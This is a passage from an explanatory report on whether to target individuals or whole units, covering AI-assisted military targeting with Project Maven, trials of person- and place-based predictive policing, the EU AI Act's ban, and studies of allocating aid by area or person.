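The military had also cut the staff who might have checked. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. According to EconoTimes, a Bloomberg investigation found that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Such a team could have compared recent images with old ones, but nobody has shown that it would have picked this site for review from so many.

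Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. The reported warnings strengthen this argument because they suggest commanders had reason to doubt the data before they acted.

The role of AI is less clear. Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes relays them, said that the record still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack. They also said that some personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Semafor's sources blamed humans, not AI, for the strike. Both accounts could be true if people failed to update the record and Maven then passed the error on.

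No one has proved that Maven made the strike more likely. Planners working without it might have chosen the same site from the same record, but a slower process might have given someone time to notice the warning or look at recent images. Maven uses information from language models, including Anthropic's Claude, but there is no public evidence that Claude's output led to the choice of this site. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have relied on Maven's recommendation.

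If Maven took the label "IRGC facility" from a database, a reviewer who checked its recommendation against the same database could also have mistaken the match for confirmation. The labels would match only because Maven had copied its label from that database.

An independent officer submitted findings to US Central Command in April, according to Cohen, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. Cohen's sources also said that by early July the military had not ordered a standard third-stage intelligence review of the strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years. Until the findings are public, most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous sources.

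### Does finer targeting reduce harm?

Supporters of these systems argue that more precise information protects civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The example town supports the basic idea. Acting on individuals affects about one person without the trait for each person with it, while acting on the ten blocks affects 24. But the total harm to bystanders is

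number of actions × average harm to bystanders per action,

and finer targeting reduces it only under certain conditions.

A more specific prediction has to be accurate enough to justify more narrowly targeted action. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in adverse conditions such as bad weather. These old figures measure object recognition in images, not the accuracy of Maven's recommendations in 2026. A faster system can produce both more correct identifications and more errors. For example, at the 84% and 60% rates, if analysts label 100 objects in the time the system labels 300, the analysts get 84 right and 16 wrong, while the system gets 180 right and 120 wrong.

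The output also has to describe the thing that justifies the action. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who said the three were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that output could not establish who was inside it.

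More detailed predictions reduce harm to bystanders only if the action also becomes narrower. That doesn't happen if a military scores individuals but bombs their homes, or if an immigration agency scores individual addresses but sends agents across a neighbourhood. More detailed predictions may then increase harm by giving more reasons to act against whole homes or neighbourhoods. In the example town, if officers search homes, each correctly flagged person exposes three bystanders to a search.

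Information about the target also has to be current. At Minab, a more detailed record that separated the school from the base could have prevented the strike, so the case doesn't support using larger units. But smaller units depend more on current information. If a building on a base becomes a school, the old record of that building is completely wrong, while a record of the whole base is still partly right.

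Reducing the harm from each action lowers total harm only if the number of actions does not rise enough to cancel the benefit. If finer targeting halves the harm from each strike, total harm still rises once the number of strikes more than doubles. Common Dreams quotes a source from +972's investigation of the Gospel who said that the military once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and could produce 100 in a day with AI. Not every target leads to a strike, but a shortage of targets no longer limits the number of strikes as it once did.

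A military must also not respond to better targeting by accepting more civilian deaths per strike. The laws of war allow some incidental civilian harm but prohibit attacks in which it would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Another source in the same investigation said the number of civilian deaths permitted in an attack on a senior official had risen from dozens to hundreds. If so, this change in policy could have outweighed any gain from more accurate identification.

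*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study by Airwars in partnership with The Intercept, examines what happened after the US introduced Maven's image-recognition models in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures for strikes attributed to US forces.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
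| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If the number of deaths per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly two thirds of the increase in deaths therefore reflects the larger number of strikes, and the rest reflects more deaths per strike. These figures do not show that Maven made strikes either safer or more dangerous overall.

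US policy changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. Changes in reporting could also have affected the counts.

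Maven might even have saved some civilians while the looser rules put more at risk, but researchers cannot tell from the totals whether it helped, did harm or had no effect. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes made with and without it. Researchers could make a much fairer comparison if the Pentagon released that information for each strike, along with the rules in force and the number of civilians expected nearby. They would still have to account for the possibility that commanders used Maven in harder cases.

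## Forecasting crime by person and by place

Airwars could not compare US strikes made with and without Maven. Policing offers better evidence because police forces have used forecasts about both places and named people to try to prevent crime, and some have let researchers test the results. Both kinds of forecasting are called *predictive policing*.

### How a place forecast works

A place-based system usually lays a grid over the city, with cells of 500 by 500 feet, little more than a city block. For each shift, it estimates how much crime to expect in every cell and marks the highest-scoring cells on officers' maps. The unit of prediction is one cell during one shift.

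PredPol, one of the first commercial systems, uses only the type, time and location of past crimes. Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, gives its published formula for the expected rate of crime in cell i at time t:

λ_i(t) = μ_i + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_n)).

Here μ_i is the cell's long-run rate, and the sum covers past crimes in the cell, at times t_n. Each crime raises the forecast by θω at first, and ω sets how quickly that increase fades. The rationale is that offenders often return to the same area soon after a crime. Suppose a cell has a long-run rate of 0.01 crimes a day, and each crime adds another 0.01, an increase that halves every week. The forecast is 0.02 just after a crime, 0.015 a week later and about 0.011 after four weeks. Even when the forecast is at its highest, the cell will most likely have no crime that day.

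HunchLab, a system that Philadelphia's police tested, could use much more information, including distances to schools and hospitals, household income, and the share of homes that were rented or vacant. It built a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions to predict whether a cell will have a crime. It then added several hundred more trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and converted the results into an expected number of crimes for each cell.

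The area police act on is larger than a single forecast cell. For *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers rode with officers for about 100 shifts. Many streets were one-way, so officers had to drive through the surrounding blocks to patrol a cell. The researchers therefore measured crime in each cell and its eight neighbours together, an area nine times as large.

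### How a person list works

A person list ranks people in police records by points or estimated risk. The Los Angeles police used one in Operation LASER. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork in the department, described the formula at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). A person got five points each for a violent crime on their record, a known gang affiliation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Too many people ended up on the list for it to be useful, so the department added one point for every police contact. Officers received bulletins on the people with the most points and were told to find, stop and question them.

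Chicago's Strategic Subject List began with a statistical model that used only two inputs, both drawn from records of people arrested together. A *first-degree link* meant that someone arrested with the person had later become a homicide victim. A *second-degree link* meant that someone arrested with the person had also been arrested with a later victim. The model counted links from the past five years, giving more weight to recent ones, and estimated the person's own risk of being killed. Some estimates were thousands of times the average risk, probably because of the curve the developers had fitted, so they capped the score at "500+".

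The later Chicago model also used a person's age at their latest arrest, gang affiliation, times they had been a victim of violence, and arrests for drugs, weapons and violence. It estimated that people in its top tier had a 27–35% chance of shooting someone or being shot within 18 months. The city's Inspector General judged the model's scores unreliable, but even if those estimates were right, about two thirds of the people in that tier would neither shoot anyone nor be shot in that period.

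### What Chicago's first list achieved

In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list and sent their names to district commanders. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) followed them for a year. The department would not assign people to the list at random, but it had left off some people with high scores, which made a comparison possible. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They weighted this group to resemble the listed people in age, arrest history, previous police contact and other characteristics, and adjusted for the remaining differences in risk score.

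People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting. After the list appeared, citywide homicides fell by about four a month, but the decline had begun earlier, and the researchers found no sign that the list had added to it.

However, listed people were 2.88 times as likely as their matched counterparts to be arrested for a shooting, according to the researchers' estimate quoted in the BBC's *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find leads in unsolved shootings. If so, officers were treating people as suspects because a model had identified them as possible victims. Another explanation is that police staff used their own intelligence to decide which high scorers to list, and may have chosen people they already suspected. The researchers did not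 have that intelligence, so they could not match on it.

Three of the 426 people on the model's list were among Chicago's 405 homicide victims in the following year. That is a rate of 0.7%, roughly 50 times the average in a city of about 2.7 million, so the model had found people at unusually high risk. But more than 99% of the people on the list were not killed, and even a programme that saved everyone on it would have prevented less than 1% of the city's homicide deaths that year.

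The pilot was also a poor test of what police could do with a good list. Commanders had no practical direction on how to help or deter the people on it. At the management meetings that the researchers observed, more than two thirds of commanders' presentations did not mention the list. Other programmes for high-risk people have had better results. In *focused deterrence*, police work with community members and service providers to warn people involved in violence and offer them help, and studies have found promising reductions in crime. These programmes generally select people through police and community knowledge, but an algorithm might do this better. In a separate Philadelphia study, described at the National Academies workshop, an algorithm identified people likely to cause serious harm better than officers and analysts did.

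### Trials of place forecasts

In the Philadelphia experiment, researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four equal groups. In "awareness" districts, officers heard at roll call which three cells HunchLab had selected for the shift. Two other groups also sent a dedicated car to the cells, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. Control districts had no access to the forecasts. The trial covered property crime for three months in 2015 and then, after a new random assignment, violent crime for three months. The table gives the differences from the control districts.

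| Condition | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | +11% | +56% |
| Marked car | −31% | +24% |
| Unmarked car | +13% | +4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 31% fall had a p-value of 0.208, so a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five if the patrols had no effect. It was also small in absolute terms. Ratcliffe told another session of the workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), that it amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled cells.

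The forecasts were better than chance. A common measure divides the share of crimes that a forecast captures by the share of the area it covers. In the control districts, the chosen cells and their neighbours covered 6.8% of the area and contained 13.9% of the property crimes during the shift, a ratio of about 2. HunchLab might have done better without the experiment's rules. It had to choose three cells in every district, however little crime there was. It also had to vary the cells slightly at random, because officers in another city had found repeated visits to the same place boring.

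The trial had little chance of detecting even a large effect. In control districts, the three cells had a property crime on 3.3% of days, compared with 1.3% in districts with marked cars. Over five districts and 90 days, that is about 15 days compared with six, a fall of 60%. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) estimate the trial's *statistical power*, the probability of a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. For a fall this large, it was about 0.14, compared with the usual target of 0.8.

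Doubling the length of the trial would have barely increased its statistical power, because it would still have compared five districts with five others. With 23 districts in each group, the power would have been 0.32. Making the patrolled areas 15 times as large would have raised it to 0.85, but this assumes that patrols would cut crime by the same percentage across the larger area, which seems doubtful with a single car. Larger areas would also put many more residents under scrutiny. Small cells limit the number of people a patrol affects, but they also make it hard to tell whether the patrol works, for much the same reason that rates in small areas are unstable.

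*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports clearer benefits from a trial in Pittsburgh. The researchers split each of the city's six police zones in half and sent extra patrols to cells forecast as hot spots in one half, switching halves each week. Over a year, cells had 24 fewer serious violent crimes (25.3%) with the extra patrols than without them, and crime did not appear to move to neighbouring cells. Foot patrols accounted for the benefit, while car patrols had no measurable effect. A simple average of the past 12 months' crimes forecast long-term hot spots most accurately, but short-lived ones needed a more complex model.

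The Indianapolis police tested what a cell's score should measure. *The Indianapolis Harmspot Policing Experiment*, by Carter, Mohler and colleagues, reports a 100-day trial across 78 patrol beats in 2019. In half the beats, the software chose cells by expected violent crime. In the other half, it chose "harmspots" by the expected cost of many kinds of harm, including $41,247 for a rape, $7,864 for a vehicle crash and $3,922 for a drug overdose. The choice of outcome changed what the police did. In harmspots, officers' most common activity was parking a marked car where drivers could see it, to prevent crashes.

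Each activity of about ten minutes in a harmspot was associated with $38.60 less social harm, while each one in a violent-crime hot spot was associated with $50 more. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the $38.60 reduction on its own may have been due to chance. Officers also decided when to patrol and did different things in the two kinds of cell, so the trial cannot separate the effect of choosing better places from that of different police work. Both groups received patrols based on forecasts, so the trial also provides little evidence on how using forecasts compares with not using them.

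### Arrests in the forecast cells

Patrols can prevent crime and still treat people in a cell unequally. Jabri studied this in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people whose police used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to the crimes used for the daytime forecasts, which changed the cells that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old forecasts without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare cells that officers were told to patrol with similar cells that the old forecast would have chosen.

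The forecasts reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents for every 1,000 cells per shift, or nearly 30%. Crime also fell when Jabri included the neighbouring cells, so it had not simply moved there. But the average forecast cell had only 9.3 serious crimes per 1,000 shifts. On more than 99% of shifts, no such crime was recorded in the forecast cell officers went to, and most of the people they met there were not involved in one.

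The effects on arrests differed by race. In the forecast cells and their neighbours, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell by about 68%. Arrests of Black people rose by about 24%, but this increase was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The gap between the two effects was statistically significant, but it came mainly from fewer arrests of white people, so it is not clear evidence that the patrols led to more arrests of Black people for violence. There was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people rose for traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion. Jabri had no data on where officers went, and these results come from a working paper about one unnamed jurisdiction.

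Other trials did not find the same pattern. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no evidence of excessive arrests in Pittsburgh, where the police policy was for officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. In Indianapolis, activity in harmspots was associated with more arrests of both Black and white people, with no significant difference between the two groups. What officers do in a cell may therefore matter as much as how the software selects it.

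### How forecasts can feed on police activity

A *feedback loop* arises when a forecast changes police activity, and that activity then changes the data behind the next forecast. In Los Angeles, this happened to individuals under Operation LASER. Suppose a person with ten points appears on a bulletin and officers then stop them five times. Their score rises to 15, the same increase as for a violent crime, and gives officers more reason to stop them again. Good behaviour cannot break the loop, because each stop adds a point even if officers find nothing. The police department ended the programme after an inspector general's audit raised concerns about civil rights and found little evidence that the programme had reduced crime.

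For places, the direction of the loop depends on how a crime enters the records. Suppose two cells each have 50 drug offences a month, and officers record 10% of offences in a cell without extra patrols and 30% in a cell with them. By chance, the first cell starts with six recorded offences and the second with five, so the software sends extra patrols to the first. Officers then record about 15 offences a month there and still about five in the second. The software keeps the extra patrols in the first cell because it appears to have three times as much drug crime, although both cells have the same amount.

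Patrolling a cell can lower its recorded burglaries, because victims usually report burglary themselves. Suppose two cells would each have ten burglaries a month without patrols, and patrolling one prevents 30% of its burglaries. Police then record seven in that cell and ten in the other. The software moves the patrol to the second cell, so it doesn't keep sending patrols to the same place.

Jabri found that patrols were associated with more calls about gunshots, which PredPol used as an input, possibly because people were more willing to report shots with police nearby. But serious crimes, most of which were also inputs, fell by about five times as much. Patrols in that jurisdiction probably lowered a cell's later scores as a result, although Jabri did not track the scores. Traffic incidents appeared to increase, but PredPol did not use them there. Leaving out offences that police mostly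 discover themselves therefore removes one of the main causes of a self-reinforcing loop, but it cannot remove every bias, because some communities report crimes less often than others.

The two methods also harm different people. A personal score applies to one named person wherever they go and, as in Pasco County, can lead officers to visit their family's home. A cell's score affects everyone who passes through, including people with no police record. A driver may get one minute of extra police attention, while a resident may face it every day and cannot easily avoid it. A force that used both methods could also connect the two feedback loops, because a stop in a forecast cell would add a point to someone's personal score.

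### Where the EU draws the line

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment relies solely on profiling them or on their personality traits and characteristics. *Profiling* means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. At the National Academies workshop, Hollywood described the ban more broadly, saying that the EU had banned person-based predictive policing.

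The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the European Commission interprets these conditions. A police force cannot avoid the ban by adding a token extra input, because any other factor must be real, substantial and meaningful. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already relies on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The Act treats those systems as high-risk and requires safeguards such as human oversight. It does not apply to systems used only for national security.

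Place forecasts are generally outside the ban. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists them under "Out of scope", though the law firm Freshfields notes an exception when police use location data to profile a person. A map built by adding up named people's scores, similar to how ICE's ELITE tool shows where its targets may live, would therefore be harder to defend as a pure place forecast.

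The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and has been enforceable since 2 August 2025. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced enforcement action under the Act's prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, so courts could interpret the law differently.

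The American lists show how uncertain the ban's boundary is. Chicago's first model predicted who would be killed, and the ban covers only predictions of offending, so a similar European list might be legal even if officers used it to look for suspects. Los Angeles scored people as likely offenders, but staff set the points by hand, and a formula that simple may not count as an AI system. It is also unclear whether a past conviction would be enough to show that a forecast did not rely solely on profiling, since the conviction is a verifiable fact about an earlier crime rather than the predicted one.

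The main argument for treating people and places differently is that the law should judge people by what they have done. A high personal score casts suspicion on someone for a crime that has not happened, which conflicts with the presumption of innocence. A high score for a map cell does not single anyone out, and police can act on it without knowing who might commit a crime, because a visible patrol can deter anyone there.

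The trials give this distinction some practical support. Patrols in forecast cells reduced crime in Pittsburgh and in Jabri's study, while Chicago's list was followed by more arrests and no measurable fall in violence. But the programmes and cities differed, and Chicago's police had no clear plan for the people on the list, so the results do not show that forecasts about places are always more useful than forecasts about people.

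### When a place stands in for its residents

The objection to this legal line is that police can target a group by targeting the place where its members live. The law firm Stevens & Bolton points out that the Commission's guidelines count place of residence among the personal characteristics covered by Article 5(1)(d). A system that called someone a likely offender solely because of their address could therefore be illegal, while one that sent officers to that person's street every night could be legal.

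Suppose 20% of the example town's 10,000 residents belong to a minority, and the police choose ten blocks of 100 people each for extra patrols. If 60% of the residents of those blocks belong to the minority, the patrols cover 600 of the minority's 2,000 members (30%) but only 400 of the other 8,000 residents (5%). Members of the minority are then six times as likely as other residents to live under extra patrols, although the system has not scored individuals or used anyone's ethnicity.

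The forecast can also affect how officers treat individuals. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at the workshop, described a concern that police could use a "high-crime area" prediction to justify more stops. An officer who stops someone partly because they are in a forecast cell is using the place's score as evidence about the person. The person would notice little difference between this and a stop based on a prediction about them, but the ban might not apply, because the software made no such prediction.

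The same residents may also benefit most from the patrols. In Pittsburgh, the number of Black and other non-white victims of serious violence fell by 39.7% in the patrolled cells. Without software, police would still choose places to patrol. Ratcliffe argues that the fair comparison is with a sergeant who sends extra officers to areas thought to be dangerous, and whose biases nobody can inspect. These are good reasons not to ban place forecasts outright, but they do not justify assuming that the forecasts are harmless to individuals. A force could check for harm by recording who its officers stop and arrest in forecast cells and comparing this with similar cells that the software did not send them to.

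## Giving help to individuals or to whole areas

An agency that distributes help has the same choice of unit as a police force. In *individual-level allocation*, it scores people and helps those with the worst scores. In *unit-level allocation*, it ranks areas or institutions, such as neighbourhoods or schools, by their averages and helps the worst-off. When the agency scores people, less help goes to those who don't need it, but the scoring costs money that could have been spent on help.

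### A model of the choice

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, modeled both methods with the same budget, B. The population consists of M units of N people each, and everyone has a welfare level between 0 and 1. Helping one person costs c and raises their welfare by a fixed amount δ, but welfare cannot exceed 1. If δ is 0.3, someone at 0.5 gains the full 0.3, while someone at 0.9 gains only 0.1. The agency wants the largest total gain in welfare.

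Targeting matters because this cap means that help is partly wasted on "high-welfare" people, whose welfare is already above 1 − δ. Everyone else gains the same δ, so in the model, helping the very poorest counts no more than helping anyone else who is not high-welfare. Let ρ_k be the share of people in unit k who are high-welfare, and ρ̄ the average of these shares.

Under individual-level allocation, the agency first pays a price p for predictions, then helps the people with the lowest predicted welfare. Even if the predictions are perfect, the total gain is at most

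V_individual = (B − p)δ/c.

Under unit-level allocation, the agency already knows each unit's ρ_k and helps the units with the lowest values. In the simplest version, everyone in those units gets help. Suppose the values of ρ_k are evenly spaced from ρ̄(1 − g) to ρ̄(1 + g), so that g measures inequality between units. If C is the cost of helping the whole population, then

V_unit ≥ (Bδ/c) × [1 − ρ̄ + gρ̄(1 − B/C)].

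The budget could achieve at most Bδ/c. If the agency chose units at random, it would get at least a share 1 − ρ̄ of this on average. The last term is the extra gain from choosing the worst-off units. The formula gives a lower bound because it ignores the smaller gains of high-welfare people.

### Grants for a quarter of the town

Suppose half of the example town's 10,000 residents are high-welfare (ρ̄ = 0.5) and g is 0.6. The high-welfare share then ranges from 20% in the worst-off block to 80% in the best-off one. The agency can afford 2,500 grants and gives them to everyone in the 25 worst-off blocks. The high-welfare share in those blocks runs from 20% to about 35% and averages 27.5%, so 72.5% of recipients gain in full. The formula gives the same result:

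1 − 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.725.

Perfect individual predictions would avoid this waste, but they are worth buying only if they cost less than 27.5% of the budget. If they cost 20%, the agency can still afford 2,000 grants and every recipient gains in full, compared with about 1,810 people under the area method. If they cost 30%, it can afford only 1,750 grants, and the area method does better.

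The break-even price is lower if high-welfare recipients also benefit. If they gained half of δ on average, helping whole areas would yield about 86% of the maximum benefit, and predictions would have to cost less than 14% of the budget to be worthwhile.

The next table shows how the break-even price changes with inequality and budget size, with ρ̄ fixed at 0.5 and the gains of high-welfare people left out.

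| Inequality between blocks (g) | Budget covers 5% of residents | Covers 25% | Covers 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40.5% | 42.5% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 21.5% | 27.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

Inequality between blocks favours the area method because a person's block then better predicts their welfare. If every block had the same mix of residents, choosing blocks would be no better than choosing people at random. The agency can help everyone in a block with little waste when almost no high-welfare residents live there.

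A small budget lets the agency concentrate on the worst-off blocks. It also means that prediction takes up a larger share of the money, because assessing the whole town costs the same however many grants are available. If each assessment costs 5% of a grant, assessing all 10,000 residents costs as much as 500 grants, which is 20% of a budget of 2,500 grants but half of a budget of 1,000. With the smaller budget, the individual method would help 500 people, while the area method would give the full benefit to at least 770.

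Shirali and colleagues prove similar results for units that are not evenly spaced, and for help that benefits poorer people more, provided that the benefit changes gradually with welfare. They also show that when the agency doesn't have the figures for units, it can often estimate them from little data. In *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, Hardt and Casacuberta (2026) explain one reason why choosing units takes less data than measuring them all accurately. The agency only needs to know which side of the cut-off each unit is on, so a rough estimate is enough for most of them. If the benefits of helping M units are evenly distributed, the agency can get within a fraction ε of the best possible result with about M/ε samples, whereas estimating every unit's benefit to accuracy ε takes about M/ε². For ε = 10%, ignoring constant factors, that is 10 samples per unit instead of 100.

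### School districts in Los Angeles, New York and Utah

In the fuller version of the model, local staff such as school officials choose who gets help within each unit and can mostly avoid its best-off members. Shirali and colleagues illustrated this version with US census data on school districts, using household income as a stand-in for welfare. They assumed that staff could skip the best-off 30% of students in each district with almost no mistakes. They also assumed that δ was 0.3, that predictions cost 20% of the budget and that the budget could cover half the districts.

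The area method did better than the individual method in eight districts of greater Los Angeles, including Compton and Torrance, and in a group of New York State districts that included Rochester and Buffalo. The individual method did better in Utah. Inequality between districts was almost twice as high in the New York group as in the Los Angeles group and four times as high as in Utah.

These comparisons used real incomes but no real aid programme, and the result depends heavily on the assumed price and the skill of local staff. If staff in the example town could perfectly identify and skip the best-off 30% of each block, the 2,500 grants would cover about 36 blocks, and the area method would yield about 96% of the maximum instead of 72.5%. Individual predictions would have to cost less than about 4% of the budget to compete. Much of the area method's advantage in this version therefore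 comes from the staff's knowledge about individuals, which the agency gets for free.

### What individual scores added in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 inputs, including test scores, family income and school size, and labelled about 11% of students high-risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 eighth-graders from four year groups. The system ranked them well, with nearly 97% of low-risk students graduating on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

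To test whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students whose scores fell just above or below a cut-off. These students should be alike except for their label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would suggest that the label had an effect. The researchers estimated that a high-risk label, rather than a moderate-risk one, raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), so the labels may have helped substantially or not at all. Liu and colleagues note that nobody systematically recorded what help students received because of their scores, which makes it hard to tell whether a weak effect would be due to the scores or to the help.

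Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models on about 160,000 of the students and tested them on the remaining 40,000. One model used all the available information, including data on individual students. The other used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Each model picked the 11% of students it rated most at risk, or roughly 4,400 students. Of those picked by the model with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the other model. The model with individual data therefore identified about 300 more students who did not graduate on time.

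Whether these 300 matter depends on how the help works. The researchers assume it raises every at-risk student's chance of graduating by the same amount. If that increase is 5 percentage points, helping 4,400 students produces 220 extra graduates with or without individual information. But if the help prevents one in eight failures to graduate on time, it produces about 215 extra graduates with individual information and 176 without. The researchers found no clear sign that the effect of a label varied between groups of students, but their estimates cover only students near the cut-offs. The students chosen on the basis of their school also had better attendance and test scores, so they may have needed less help to graduate.

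School information worked well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Choosing whole schools also allows help that can't be given to one student at a time, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data from whole schools or districts gave equally reliable predictions and a "much more actionable" way to raise graduation rates. The second claim is plausible, but the gap between 61% and 68% shows that leaving out individual information reduced accuracy somewhat.

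Choosing whom to help by school misses struggling students at good schools. About 10% of the test students were outside the school-based high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. These students would probably have more support at school but would be less likely to get the extra help.

The state's individual scores had a different fault: they differed by race among students at equal risk. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the predicted chance of graduating was around 35% for White students and closer to 60% for non-White students. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have put White students ahead of non-White students.

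Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their findings to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

### Preventing evictions in St. Louis

Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) challenge two assumptions of the Shirali model in *Who Pays the RENT?*, using the example of canvassers who tell tenants about help with avoiding eviction. Canvassers have no local official to tell them who can manage without help, so under the area method they have to visit every property. The cost of a visit also depends on its distance from the last one, whereas in the Shirali model the cost is the same for each person wherever they live.

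Suppose each visit costs 1, reaching a new neighbourhood costs 10, and each neighbourhood has 100 properties, of which 10 are high-risk. Visiting every property in a neighbourhood costs 110 and reaches 10 high-risk properties. Visiting only the high-risk properties costs 20 per neighbourhood, so the same money covers five neighbourhoods and reaches 50 high-risk properties. If reaching a new neighbourhood costs 50, visiting every property in it costs 150 and visiting only the high-risk ones costs 60. The money for one full neighbourhood then covers targeted visits in two, reaching 20 high-risk properties. In this example, higher travel costs reduce the advantage of targeting but do not remove it.

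The researchers tested both methods on risk scores and court records for 26,770 residential properties in St. Louis City and St. Louis County. Each score was for a property, which could contain several homes, so "individual" targeting here means choosing buildings. Over three months, 24.7% of the County's high-risk properties had an eviction, compared with 0.5% of its other properties. In the City, the figures were 7.8% and 0.8%.

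Targeting found many more evictions in almost every comparison. The exception was a County comparison with a small budget, very high travel costs and a rule that canvassers visit the highest-risk properties first. The researchers also estimated how many evictions the visits would prevent, assuming each visit cut a property's risk by 30%. With a budget large enough to visit every property in three County neighbourhoods, targeting would prevent 67 evictions and the area method 12. Because the 30% is assumed, these figures are useful for comparing the two methods but are not evidence that canvassing works.

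The budget in this comparison covers travel but not the cost of making the predictions, which also favors targeting individuals. This probably doesn't change the result, because the gap between the two methods is wide. If evictions prevented rose in proportion to spending, predictions could use up about four fifths of the budget before the area method prevented as many.

Part of the disagreement with Shirali and colleagues comes from differences in how common the problem is. In the worked case, half of the town's residents could benefit fully from a grant. In St. Louis City, only about 7% of properties were high-risk. If neighbourhood rates were evenly spaced around that average, the worst neighbourhood could have at most 14% of its properties at high risk, so at least 86% of visits there would go to properties that were not high-risk. The area method would do much better if nearly all the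 high-risk properties were in a few neighbourhoods.

High-risk properties were not concentrated in a few St. Louis neighbourhoods, even though the city is one of the most segregated in the United States. Mashiat and colleagues simulated cities by putting the riskiest properties in one neighbourhood, the next riskiest in a second, and so on, then shuffling them. The amount of shuffling ranged from 0 to almost 1, where any arrangement is about equally likely. Targeting individual properties had little advantage until the amount of shuffling came close to 1, but the simulations that best matched St. Louis all had values of about 0.99 or higher. Segregation by race and income therefore does not guarantee that the problem an agency wants to address is concentrated enough for the area method. The two papers' inequality figures are not comparable, because the Gini index in the St. Louis study rises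 as risk spreads out.

### What privacy adds to the choice

Jacobsen and Kohli also object to the Shirali model's assumption that local knowledge is free. The model includes the cost of targeting individuals across the whole population but not within each unit. In their version, everyone in a chosen unit gets help. They still find that targeting areas works better than targeting individuals when budgets are small, data are expensive, average welfare is low and inequality is high. Targeting areas also works better when individual outcomes are hard to predict, because random differences between people largely cancel out in an average.

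Their version also lets the agency assess only part of the population. In the example town, if an assessment costs 5% of a grant, the agency could assess about 4,550 residents chosen at random and give grants to the roughly 2,270 who are not high-welfare. That is more than the 2,000 it could help after assessing everyone, but the other 5,450 residents would have no chance of a grant.

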